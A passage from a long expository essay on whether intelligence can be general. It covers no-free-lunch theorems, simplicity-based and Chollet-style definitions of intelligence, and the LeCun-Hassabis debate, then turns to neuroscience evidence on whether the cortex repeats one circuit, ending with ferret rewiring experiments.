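David Wolpert proved a precise version of this claim in 1996. In a simple form, there is a finite set of inputs and k possible labels, and a target function f gives each input its correct label. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. It may use any procedure at all, provided that the choice of training inputs does not depend on f. If every possible f counts equally, then for every learner

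average error on the unseen inputs = 1 − 1/k.

With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A tiny case shows why. Suppose an island has three kinds of berry, A, B and C, and each is either poisonous (0) or safe (1). That makes eight possible islands, from 000, where all three are poisonous, to 111, where all are safe. A visitor knows about A and B and has to guess C. One visitor assumes that C is like B, and another assumes the opposite:

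| Labels of A and B | Islands that fit | "C is like B" is right on | "C is the opposite of B" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each visitor is right on exactly four of the eight islands, and so is anyone who follows one of the 14 other possible rules. Each row contains two islands that differ only in C, so any guess is right on one and wrong on the other. Tossing a coin does no better, since it is right half the time on both. The same proof works for larger problems, because among all the functions that fit the training examples, each possible label for an unseen input is correct equally often.

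With two labels, a learner's success on one problem also implies an equal failure on another, however much computing power it has. If it gets 90% of the unseen inputs right on one problem, it gets 90% wrong on the problem with the same training examples and every unseen label reversed.

### The reply from simplicity

The theorem depends on giving all possible problems equal weight, but nobody faces such a mixture. If someone labelled a million photographs "cat" or "not cat" by drawing at random from all possible labellings, each label would be a coin toss, and two nearly identical pictures of one cat would get different labels half the time. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit them well.

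They describe this structure with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x in a given programming language. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most sequences can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, but there are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Data drawn uniformly at random therefore almost always have no usable pattern. Goldblum and his co-authors consider such data extremely uncommon in practice.

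If the data do have a short description, a preference for simplicity is enough to learn them. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s, and a simple version works as follows:

1. A learner has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. It gives every program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. With a suitable coding, these weights add up to no more than 1.
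2. It predicts the digit that has more total weight behind it, and discards every program that turns out to be wrong.
3. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong digit and disappears. After m mistakes, no more than 2⁻ᵐ is left.
4. The learner never discards the shortest correct program, of length K, so at least 2⁻ᴷ always remains. It follows that m can't be greater than K.

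If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, this learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The guarantee covers every sequence that a program can produce, so the learner is general in a strong sense. This doesn't contradict Wolpert, because a typical random sequence of n digits has a complexity of about n, and a limit of n mistakes in n guesses guarantees nothing. But nobody can build this learner. It would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which get stuck without ever producing the next digit, and no procedure can identify all of those in advance.

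Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula, as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives it, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
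- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Because the weights are unequal, some agents score higher than others, and "more generally intelligent" has a definite meaning.

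### Problems with the appeal to simplicity

The score depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program. They consider this a strength of the measure, and the extra bits hardly matter for very long descriptions. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

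Suppose one agent earns the full reward of 1 in environment M and nothing in N, and another agent does the reverse. If M takes 10 bits to describe on the reference machine and N takes 20, the first agent's score from these two environments is 1,024 times the second's. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the second agent's score is 1,024 times the first's. Requiring the machine to resemble an ordinary programming language would rule out odd choices, but people designed those languages to make their own tasks easy to describe. The ranking would then reflect human interests, which the definition was meant to avoid.

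The weighting also puts nearly all the emphasis on problems with very short descriptions. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Describing the job of running a hospital ward would take far more, so an agent could fail at every human job and lose almost none of its score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes a similar criticism and adds that the weighting is used in place of an actual measure of difficulty.

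Simplicity may also be a poor guide to the truth in a particular case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on decisions with missing data, supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If a doctor has records only of patients who took a drug, choosing the simplest explanation won't show what would have happened to them without it. Ordinary knowledge is also full of irregularities, so a simpler rule can be wrong, as when a child says "goed" instead of "went".

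Even when it is right to prefer simple rules, which rule is simplest can depend on the learner. People find "copy the number" simpler than the rule Marcus's networks learned from even numbers, but it was not simple for those networks, which had to learn each digit separately.

These are serious problems for Legg and Hutter's formula, but the reply to Wolpert depends only on the weaker claim that the tasks people care about share structure that one learner can exploit. Whether they do is a factual question about those tasks, and it can't be settled by a theorem about all possible problems. Henighan and colleagues found encouraging evidence for the claim when nearly identical transformers improved smoothly on images, video and mathematics.

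### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, proposed a different measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, relative to prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, a learner's score on one task is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

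and its intelligence is the average over the tasks in the chosen scope, with more weight for more valuable tasks. Prior knowledge is whatever part of the solution the learner has at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalising is difficult when the situations in the test differ greatly from those in training.

Chollet divides because developers can otherwise raise a program's skill just by giving it more training or built-in answers. Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well. One learned from 20 games, another needed 20 million, and a programmer gave the third a table with the best move in every position. By Chollet's definition, the program that learned from 20 games is by far the most intelligent, and the one with the table shows no intelligence at all. His ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea by giving the solver only a few examples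 of each unfamiliar rule.

On this account, nobody can call a learner general without specifying the tasks, and high scores on many tasks are not enough. A language model may pick up a new format from three examples, but its earlier training on trillions of words makes this less impressive. If Zador is right that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance, people also start with a lot of prior knowledge, and their fast learning is less impressive than it seems. Nobody knows how to measure the knowledge in a newborn brain, so comparisons between people and machines remain rough.

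Chollet wrote that human intelligence is only "general" in a limited sense. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote this remark and call it a contradiction in terms. They accept most of his definition but drop the word "general". They also reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, and would instead measure how quickly a system learns useful new tasks, including tasks no human can do.

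Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. If a developer spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so they conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. This reasoning depends on every task needing its own share. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can share energy, but add that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each.

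They do accept the Bitter Lesson, but they think a general method can produce a specialised system. For example, they expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, while the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

### LeCun and Hassabis

One of Goldfeder's co-authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In December 2025 he argued publicly about generality with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, which he said people "suck" at because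 they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" and said that such an architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He thought the chess example supported his own view, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

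Much of this dispute is about the word "general". LeCun uses it for a system that could solve every problem, and Hassabis agrees that no finite system can. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun calls part of the disagreement "a question of vocabulary". He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he objects to calling human-level ability "general" because a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess.

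Neither man's strongest statement settles much. Hassabis's theoretical claim is too easy for a learner to satisfy. Somebody with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out a chess program by hand, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take 32 years. Goldfeder and colleagues make the general objection that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But that fraction is no better as a measure of generality, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find, and nobody loses anything by failing at them.

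The remaining dispute is about how far a brain or a machine can go beyond the tasks that shaped it, given a reasonable amount of time and data. LeCun's best evidence is that people are poor at things that turned out to be easy for computers, such as chess and calculating logarithms. Hassabis's is that people learned to do mathematics and build aircraft, for which evolution cannot have prepared them specifically. Both are right about the facts, but Hassabis's examples matter more for the prospects of AI, because a system with a human range of abilities would be very useful even if it had human weaknesses, and it could use a chess program when it needed one, as people do.

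### LeCun on language models in 2026

LeCun and Hassabis agree more about current technology. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that both thought large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said today's systems were "nowhere near" it, though The Decoder reports that he thinks AGI is possible within five years.

LeCun's main argument concerns prediction. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, perhaps 50,000 entries. A black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions, so no model can list a probability for each. A model can instead predict one colour value at a time, as Henighan and colleagues' models did. LeCun told Manyika that cutting video into such pieces doesn't work very well because so many of the details are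 unpredictable.

He prefers a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts a summary of the scene. In a video of a car passing a tree, one network, the encoder, might keep the car's position and speed but drop the fluttering of the leaves. A second network predicts the next summary from the current one. Training has to prevent the encoder from producing the same summary for every scene, which would make prediction trivially easy. If the predictor also takes an action as input, the system becomes a "world model" that can compare the likely results of different actions and choose a plan.

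LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes the answer wrong. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, or to a system that produces many answers and uses a second network to choose the best. LeCun describes systems of the second kind to Manyika but calls them a very primitive form of search.

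LeCun's public statements in 2026 varied in strength. He told *Wired* that language models were becoming really good at writing code but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all", according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At a conference in June, he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", as Observer reports in *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He has a financial interest in the alternative, since his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build world models, while Hassabis runs a laboratory that develops language models.

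In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports him as saying that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. This is an argument about efficiency, as in Chollet's definition. But that definition also counts the teenager's roughly 17 years of watching how objects and people move, and whatever evolution built in, so "a few hours" greatly understates what the skill required.

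LeCun believes all intelligence is specialised, but he does not side with Minsky or Marcus. He hopes developers can pretrain a generic encoder and predictor on data from many sources and adapt them to a particular science with little extra data. He and his co-authors doubt that any single architecture will be enough, but he told Manyika that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", which is close to what Karnofsky considered possible in 2016.

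## Whether the cortex has the same circuit everywhere

LeCun's plan for a generic encoder and predictor that researchers adapt to each science resembles Mountcastle's idea that the cortex repeats one circuit. Neuroscientists can check part of that idea directly by counting the neurons in different areas, tracing their connections and recording their electrical activity. So far, they have found that areas share a general structure but differ in many details. It is harder to say whether these differences are variations in the settings of one circuit or amount to different circuits.

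### The canonical microcircuit

The best-known candidate for a shared circuit is the canonical microcircuit, a proposed standard pattern of connections among the layers of the cortex. Anatomists number the layers from 1 at the surface to 6 at the bottom. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* gives the basic route of a signal:

1. The thalamus, which passes on signals from the eyes, ears and skin, excites cells in layer 4.
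2. Layer 4 excites layers 2 and 3, the "superficial" layers above it.
3. Layers 2 and 3 excite layers 5 and 6, the "deep" layers.
4. Layers 5 and 6 send signals back to the thalamus, where they can affect what it passes on next.

Cells also excite their neighbours, which strengthens weak signals. This is important because, as Hawkins noted, few of the synapses on cells in layer 4 carry signals from outside the area. Suppose that each unit of activity in a group of cells comes back as w units through the cells' connections with one another. An input x then grows to

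x + wx + w²x + … = x/(1 − w).

With w = 0.8, an input of 1 produces a response of 5. If w reached 1, activity would grow without limit, so the circuit also needs inhibitory cells. The excitatory cells drive the inhibitory ones, which then damp the excitatory cells.

Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed the circuit in 1989. According to *Dynamics of neocortical networks*, they recorded from inside single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised cats and studied the neurons' shapes. They simplified the cortex to three groups of cells: excitatory cells in layers 2 to 4, excitatory cells in layers 5 and 6, and inhibitory cells. They called the result a microcircuit for the neocortex in general, although their data came from one area in one species.

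The scheme leaves out a lot, including every connection between cortical areas. The order of the steps is also uncertain. Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, point out that deep layers can become active independently of the superficial ones, which should not happen if signals always take the standard route. The motor cortex is also hard to fit into the scheme because it largely lacks layer 4, where the route begins. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* accepts that all areas may share a canonical circuit but argues that the motor cortex needs to be considered separately. Researchers who map the motor cortex's circuits use the deep output layers as their reference point instead of layer 4.

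### Predictive coding as the circuit's job

A wiring diagram does not show what the circuit computes. In 2012 André Bastos and colleagues proposed that the circuit carries out predictive coding, in which levels of the cortex exchange predictions and corrections.

Their proposal relies on a difference between the connections that run up the hierarchy and those that run down it. According to *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding*, connections to higher areas start mostly in the superficial layers and end in layer 4, while connections to lower areas start mostly in the deep layers and end in every layer except layer 4. Bastos and colleagues suggested that the deep cells send predictions down and the superficial cells send errors up.

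For example, suppose a higher area predicts that some cells in a lower area will fire 50 times a second, but they fire only 30 times. The error is 30 − 50 = −20. In a simple version of the theory, the higher area then adjusts its prediction by

change = η × error/σ²,

where η sets the size of the step and σ² measures how unreliable the signal is. Let η be 0.5. In good light, when σ² is 1, the prediction falls by 10, to 40. In fog, when σ² is 5, it falls by only 2, because the mismatch may be noise. Bastos and colleagues' circuit assigns this weighting to inhibitory cells.

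Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a circuit needs another way to represent negative errors. *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding*, a 2025 modelling study, uses one group of cells that responds when the input is stronger than predicted and another that responds when it is weaker. The study cites experimental evidence that neurons fall into such groups. Its model network, built from excitatory cells and several types of inhibitory cell, shows that a circuit of realistic parts could represent errors this way, which is weaker evidence than finding that the cortex does.

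Das, Ray and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain*, list several other findings in favour of predictive coding. The brain responds less to a stimulus that keeps repeating and more to one that breaks a pattern. It also responds when an expected stimulus fails to appear. The weaker response to repetition may have a simpler explanation, which is that neurons become less responsive with repeated use. The response to a missing stimulus is harder to explain without some kind of prediction. But none of these effects shows that superficial cells carry the errors and deep cells carry the predictions.

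Rhythms in the cortex provide some evidence about the layers. Superficial layers show stronger fast rhythms, and deep layers show stronger slow ones. Bastos and colleagues argued that one would expect this pattern if errors are brief and predictions last longer. Later recordings have found the same pattern in many areas. But the strength of a rhythm does not show what information the cells are sending, so the pattern would also fit other theories. *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?*, a 2015 analysis of the Bastos model, concludes that the central issue is how the cells compute the error, and that a gap remains between the mathematics and specific neural mechanisms.

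If the theory is right, it would also suggest how the cortex learns. Das and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Millidge and others that networks using predictive coding can approximate the weight changes of backpropagation, and under certain conditions reproduce them exactly. Each connection needs only information available nearby, which removes one common objection to the idea that brains learn in a way similar to backpropagation. But the result is about artificial networks and doesn't show which rule real synapses follow.

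### How many neurons are in a column?

In principle, counting neurons is a simpler test of uniformity. If the cortex repeats one small unit, then equal patches of its surface might have equal numbers of neurons underneath. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, counted the neurons in strips 30 micrometres wide that ran through the full depth of the cortex. They compared six regions, including motor, touch, visual and frontal cortex, in mice, rats, cats, monkeys and people. They found about 110 neurons per strip almost everywhere. Each strip lay under 750 square micrometres of surface, which gives

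110 ÷ 750 × 1,000,000 ≈ 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre.

The exception was V1 in primates, for which *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* gives about 270 neurons per strip. The near-constant count elsewhere encouraged the idea that the whole cortex consists of standard "minicolumns", each with the same mix of cells and the same internal connections.

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) disputed the count in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*. They found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface varied threefold across nine primate species and the closely related tree shrew. *The elephant brain in numbers* later extended the comparison, giving averages of 122,998 for the squirrel monkey, 80,064 for humans and 10,752 for the elephant.

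These figures rule out a column with the same number of neurons in every mammal. They are weaker evidence on whether the areas of a single brain are alike, because each species could have its own circuit, sparse in an elephant and dense in a monkey, repeated across its cortex. *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates* (Collins, Airey and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence on this. The study examined one hemisphere each from two galagos (small primates related to lemurs), an owl monkey, a macaque and a baboon.

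The researchers divided the cortical sheet into many samples and counted the neurons in each with the isotropic fractionator, a method that *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes. They broke each sample down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei floated separately, mixed it until the nuclei were evenly spread, stained them and counted the neurons' nuclei in a small portion. If a hundredth of the liquid contains 50,000 neurons' nuclei, the whole sample had about 5 million neurons. This method avoids relying on a few narrow strips that may not be typical.

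In primates generally, V1 has the highest neuron density, other visual areas are fairly dense, and the motor cortex has a low density. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) found that density varied both between and within areas. It tended to fall from the back of the brain to the front, except in one prefrontal region, where it was unusually high.

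A difference in density does not necessarily contradict Rockel and colleagues, because they counted neurons under a given area of surface. Cortex with 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and a thickness of 1.5 millimetres has 150,000 neurons under each square millimetre, and so does cortex that is half as dense and twice as thick. Checking whether thickness offsets density also requires the surface area of each sample, which Collins and her colleagues reported only for the galagos and the baboon. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* provides more direct evidence. It reports that the number of neurons under a square millimetre varies systematically between areas in mice, and that it rises with both density and thickness.

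*Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) nevertheless repeated the 1980 study with modern sampling methods and confirmed its result. It examined four areas in four species, so the other studies may have found more variation partly because they sampled far more of the cortex. Even the defenders' figures now have more than one exception. Later counts put V1 in primates at about 2.5 times the usual number and the neighbouring visual area, V2, at about 1.7 times. The figure of about 110 neurons may describe many areas reasonably well, but it does not hold for the whole cortex.

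The argument about neuron numbers has only limited bearing on whether the circuit is the same everywhere, because two strips of 110 neurons could be connected in entirely different ways, and the same wiring plan might work with 80 neurons or with 270.

The concept of the column has also become controversial. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, point out that researchers use "column" for structures of very different sizes, from a band of cells tens of micrometres wide to a large group of columns in V1. They argue that the concept was mainly meant to identify a building block that performs the same computation everywhere, and that it may have failed to do so. Some critics want to stop using it or replace it with the canonical microcircuit. One reason for doubt is that ocular dominance columns, bands of visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye, are present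 in some species and absent in closely related ones. If an animal can see without them, they may not be essential to how the cortex works.

### Differences between areas

Marcus and colleagues proposed that the cortex consists of different building blocks, and they collected evidence that it isn't uniform. Most of a neuron's excitatory inputs arrive at dendritic spines, which are tiny bumps on its branches. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, for example, have on average up to 23 times as many spines as pyramidal cells in primary visual areas.

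The figure comes from research by Guy Elston and compares human prefrontal cells with V1 cells from macaques. Using two species probably does not distort it much, because V1 cells are similar across primates. Prefrontal cells vary much more, and are larger and have more spines in species with a larger prefrontal cortex. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that, in macaques and marmosets, spine density and branch complexity increase gradually from V1 to V2 and on to visual areas further forward.

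The mix of inhibitory cells also differs between cortical areas. Neuroscientists sort these cells partly by the calcium-binding proteins they contain. Marcus and colleagues report that about 75% of inhibitory cells in V1 contain parvalbumin, whereas the largest group in the prefrontal cortex, about 45%, contains calretinin. Many parvalbumin cells inhibit pyramidal cells close to the cell body, while many calretinin cells inhibit other inhibitory cells. A different mix could therefore change how the circuit responds even if each type of cell did the same thing everywhere.

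In the motor cortex, the main local pathway runs down from layer 2 to layer 5. Primary sensory areas have prominent upward pathways, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2. This is more likely to be a real difference in circuitry than differences in the number of spines are, because it concerns which cells drive which others.

Neurons in the frontal cortex are also considerably more likely to excite one another than those in primary sensory areas. If this raises w from 0.8 to 0.9, the response x/(1 − w) to the same input doubles, from 5 to 10, and the activity takes about twice as long to fade after the input stops. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some frontal ones briefly strengthen, which would prolong the activity further. A circuit in V1 could therefore follow a changing image while a similar circuit in the prefrontal cortex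 held a phone number in memory. The measurements do not determine whether it is better to describe these as two building blocks, as Marcus would, or as one program with different settings, as Byrnes would.

### Which cell types do the areas share?

Atlases of cell types allow a broader comparison because they can cover many kinds of cell. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex. They found the same 24 broad subclasses of cell in all eight areas, but the proportions of the excitatory subclasses varied substantially. V1 stood out because it had more layer 4 cells, a different balance of excitatory and inhibitory cells, and some specialised inhibitory types.

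Atapour, Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers*, mapped a single marker across the entire cortex of the marmoset, a small monkey. The marker, calbindin, is another calcium-binding protein, found mostly in inhibitory cells. They trained an image-recognition network on 4,072 small samples with the calbindin cells marked by hand, then used it to count these cells in one hemisphere from each of three animals.

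The density of calbindin cells ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre. This was partly because some areas have more neurons of every kind. But calbindin cells also made up a larger share of all neurons where they were densest, with especially high shares in the core auditory areas and V1. In areas further from the senses, relatively more of them were in the deep layers. Atapour and colleagues conclude that areas differ in their internal circuitry, which they think reflects different functional needs.

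Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, reviewed research on the main groups of mammals and also found remarkable consistency between species, especially among marsupials and placental mammals. They share types of neuron, the electrical properties of pyramidal cells and the way those cells form circuits. Mahon suggests that evolution preserved core principles and added adaptations in particular species.

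These studies suggest that cortical areas share most of their cell types but combine them in different proportions. This gives some support to Mountcastle's view, since evolution did not produce a new set of cells for each area. But the same cell types can form different circuits, so we would also expect areas to share them if Marcus's building-block account is right.

### A "ubiquitous" pattern of activity

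If the areas use the same circuit, they might also show the same pattern of activity across the layers. Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues looked for a shared pattern in 14 areas of the macaque cortex, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. They inserted thin probes with a row of 16 to 32 contacts that each picked up the combined electrical activity of many nearby cells. At each frequency, they compared the signal strength at every contact with the strongest signal on the probe.

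Fast "gamma" rhythms (50 to 150 cycles a second) were strongest in the superficial layers, and slower "alpha-beta" rhythms (10 to 30 cycles a second) in the deep layers. The depth at which the two were equally strong corresponded to layer 4, which the researchers checked in some areas by marking the tissue and locating the contacts under a microscope. The pattern appeared even in a premotor area without a clear layer 4. Recordings from marmosets and humans were very similar to those from macaques, but recordings from mice were less so.

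The word "ubiquitous" needs some qualification, because the pattern was not detected in every recording. In the main set of 810 recordings, the researchers identified it by hand in 61%. A computer program that looked for it in fixed frequency bands found it in 64%, and a more flexible one found it in 81%. The programs rarely found it when the order of the contacts was shuffled, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Recordings from the same area resembled one another slightly more than recordings from different areas did. This difference was statistically significant, so the shared pattern varies somewhat between areas.

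In a preprint later in 2024, Mackey and colleagues challenged the claim that the pattern is ubiquitous. Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues, including Bastos, replied in another preprint, *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies* (2025). According to the reply, Mackey's group questioned whether the pattern was present in its own recordings from V1 and two auditory areas. The group also argued that the flexible program tries so many frequency bands that it could produce false positives, and that it could mistake an upside-down pattern for the right one. Mackey's group preferred an established method that locates layer 4 by where electric current first flows into the cells after a stimulus.

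Major and colleagues reanalysed the critics' data and found the pattern by hand in 42 of 64 recordings (66%). After they revised the program to address the criticisms, it found the pattern in 78% of the critics' recordings and 80% of those from Major's group. They also object that Mackey's group tested the established method's accuracy against that same method, whereas Major's group had checked positions in the tissue itself. Two other laboratories contributed data that showed the pattern and joined as co-authors.

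The reply makes a good case that the pattern is common, although it comes from researchers defending their own result. The two data sets look much alike, since people found the pattern by hand in roughly two-thirds of the recordings in each. Its absence from the other recordings could be due to noise, a badly angled probe, or real differences in the cortex. Even if areas of the cortex share a rhythm, their computations could differ, because the rhythm may reflect little more than the size and arrangement of the cells in each layer.

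### What would show a shared learning rule?

None of these findings directly shows how the cortex learns. Areas that look different may still use the same learning rule, just as AI developers train networks of many shapes and sizes with backpropagation. A shared rule could even cause some of the differences between areas. For example, if prefrontal cells receive more varied signals than visual cells, the same rule might lead them to keep more synapses.

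Areas that look alike may also learn in different ways. Marcus and colleagues imagine two cells in layer 5 that look identical under a microscope. One adds or removes synapses when it contacts a cell with a particular molecular label. The other strengthens its connections with neurons that are active at the same time. An anatomist who studied only the cells' shapes and positions would put them in the same category.

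Detailed wiring maps would be more informative, especially maps of distant areas of the same brain. Researchers could calculate how likely each type of cell is to connect to each other type in areas such as the visual, motor and prefrontal cortex, and then allow for differences in cell numbers. If the same pairs of types connected everywhere, the case for a common circuit would be much stronger. If a connection common in V1 was absent from the prefrontal cortex, it would be less convincing to call the difference a change of settings. The MICrONS project's 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about half a billion synapses, but it covers only visual areas.

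Recordings can already provide a rougher comparison across the whole cortex. Matsuda, Shirakami and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes*, took thin slices from eight regions in each hemisphere of the mouse brain and recorded from about 1,000 neurons at a time. They inferred a connection from one neuron to another if adding the first neuron's activity predicted the second's better than the second's own past activity alone. Frontal regions had more densely packed active neurons, thicker cortex and stronger connections with the deep layers. The slices were cut off from the rest of the brain, so signals arriving from elsewhere during the recordings could not have caused these differences, though the animals' earlier experience might have. Each region's results came from only two to four mice.

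Even a complete wiring map records only the results of learning up to that moment. To compare the rules themselves, researchers would have to make the same types of cell fire in the same way in several areas and measure how their connections change. In a simple Hebbian rule,

change in strength = η × activity of the sending cell × activity of the receiving cell.

If visual and frontal synapses both followed this formula with different values of η, they would share a rule with different settings. The rules themselves would differ if the same activity strengthened synapses in one area and weakened them in the other. The comparison would need to use the same types of synapse in animals of the same age, because learning rules can vary even within one area. A match would still not show which signals guide learning in each area, and in Marblestone's proposal much of the specialisation comes from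 those signals.

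## Whether one part of the cortex can do another's work

Experimenters can test whether areas of the cortex share a learning algorithm by sending one area the signals that normally go to another, though they cannot yet compare learning rules across the cortex synapse by synapse. If every area runs the same general algorithm, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process images. It should do this badly or not at all if each area has machinery for its own job. Surgeons have tried this in newborn animals. Blindness, deafness and amputation, which deprive an area of its usual input, provide less controlled tests.

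### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

The best-known experiments come from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, and Cannell cites them in support of his universal learning machine. In an ordinary ferret, signals from the eyes reach V1 through a part of the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Signals from the ears reach the primary auditory cortex (A1) through a different part, the medial geniculate nucleus, or auditory thalamus. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, describe how they diverted the visual signals:

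1. One day after birth, they destroyed the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain where many fibres from the retina normally end.
2. They also cut off the auditory thalamus from the fibres that bring it signals about sound.
3. Fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus, which now lacked its usual input.
4. The auditory thalamus passed the visual signals on to A1 through its normal connections, which the surgeons had not touched.

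At that age, fibres from the thalamus have not yet entered the main part of the developing cortex. A1 therefore received visual signals from the start, before it had organised itself around sound.

The researchers then looked for an arrangement of neurons typical of V1. Many neurons there respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. Patches for all the different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres.

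Sharma and his colleagues showed striped patterns to adult ferrets and measured brain activity from tiny changes in the light the cortex reflected. They found no response to the stripes in the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets, but in four rewired animals the primary auditory cortex (A1) contained a map of the stripes' angles. They also injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres to find which cells were connected to the injection site.

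| | V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual response |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of the patches | smallest | intermediate | largest |
| Regularity of the connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

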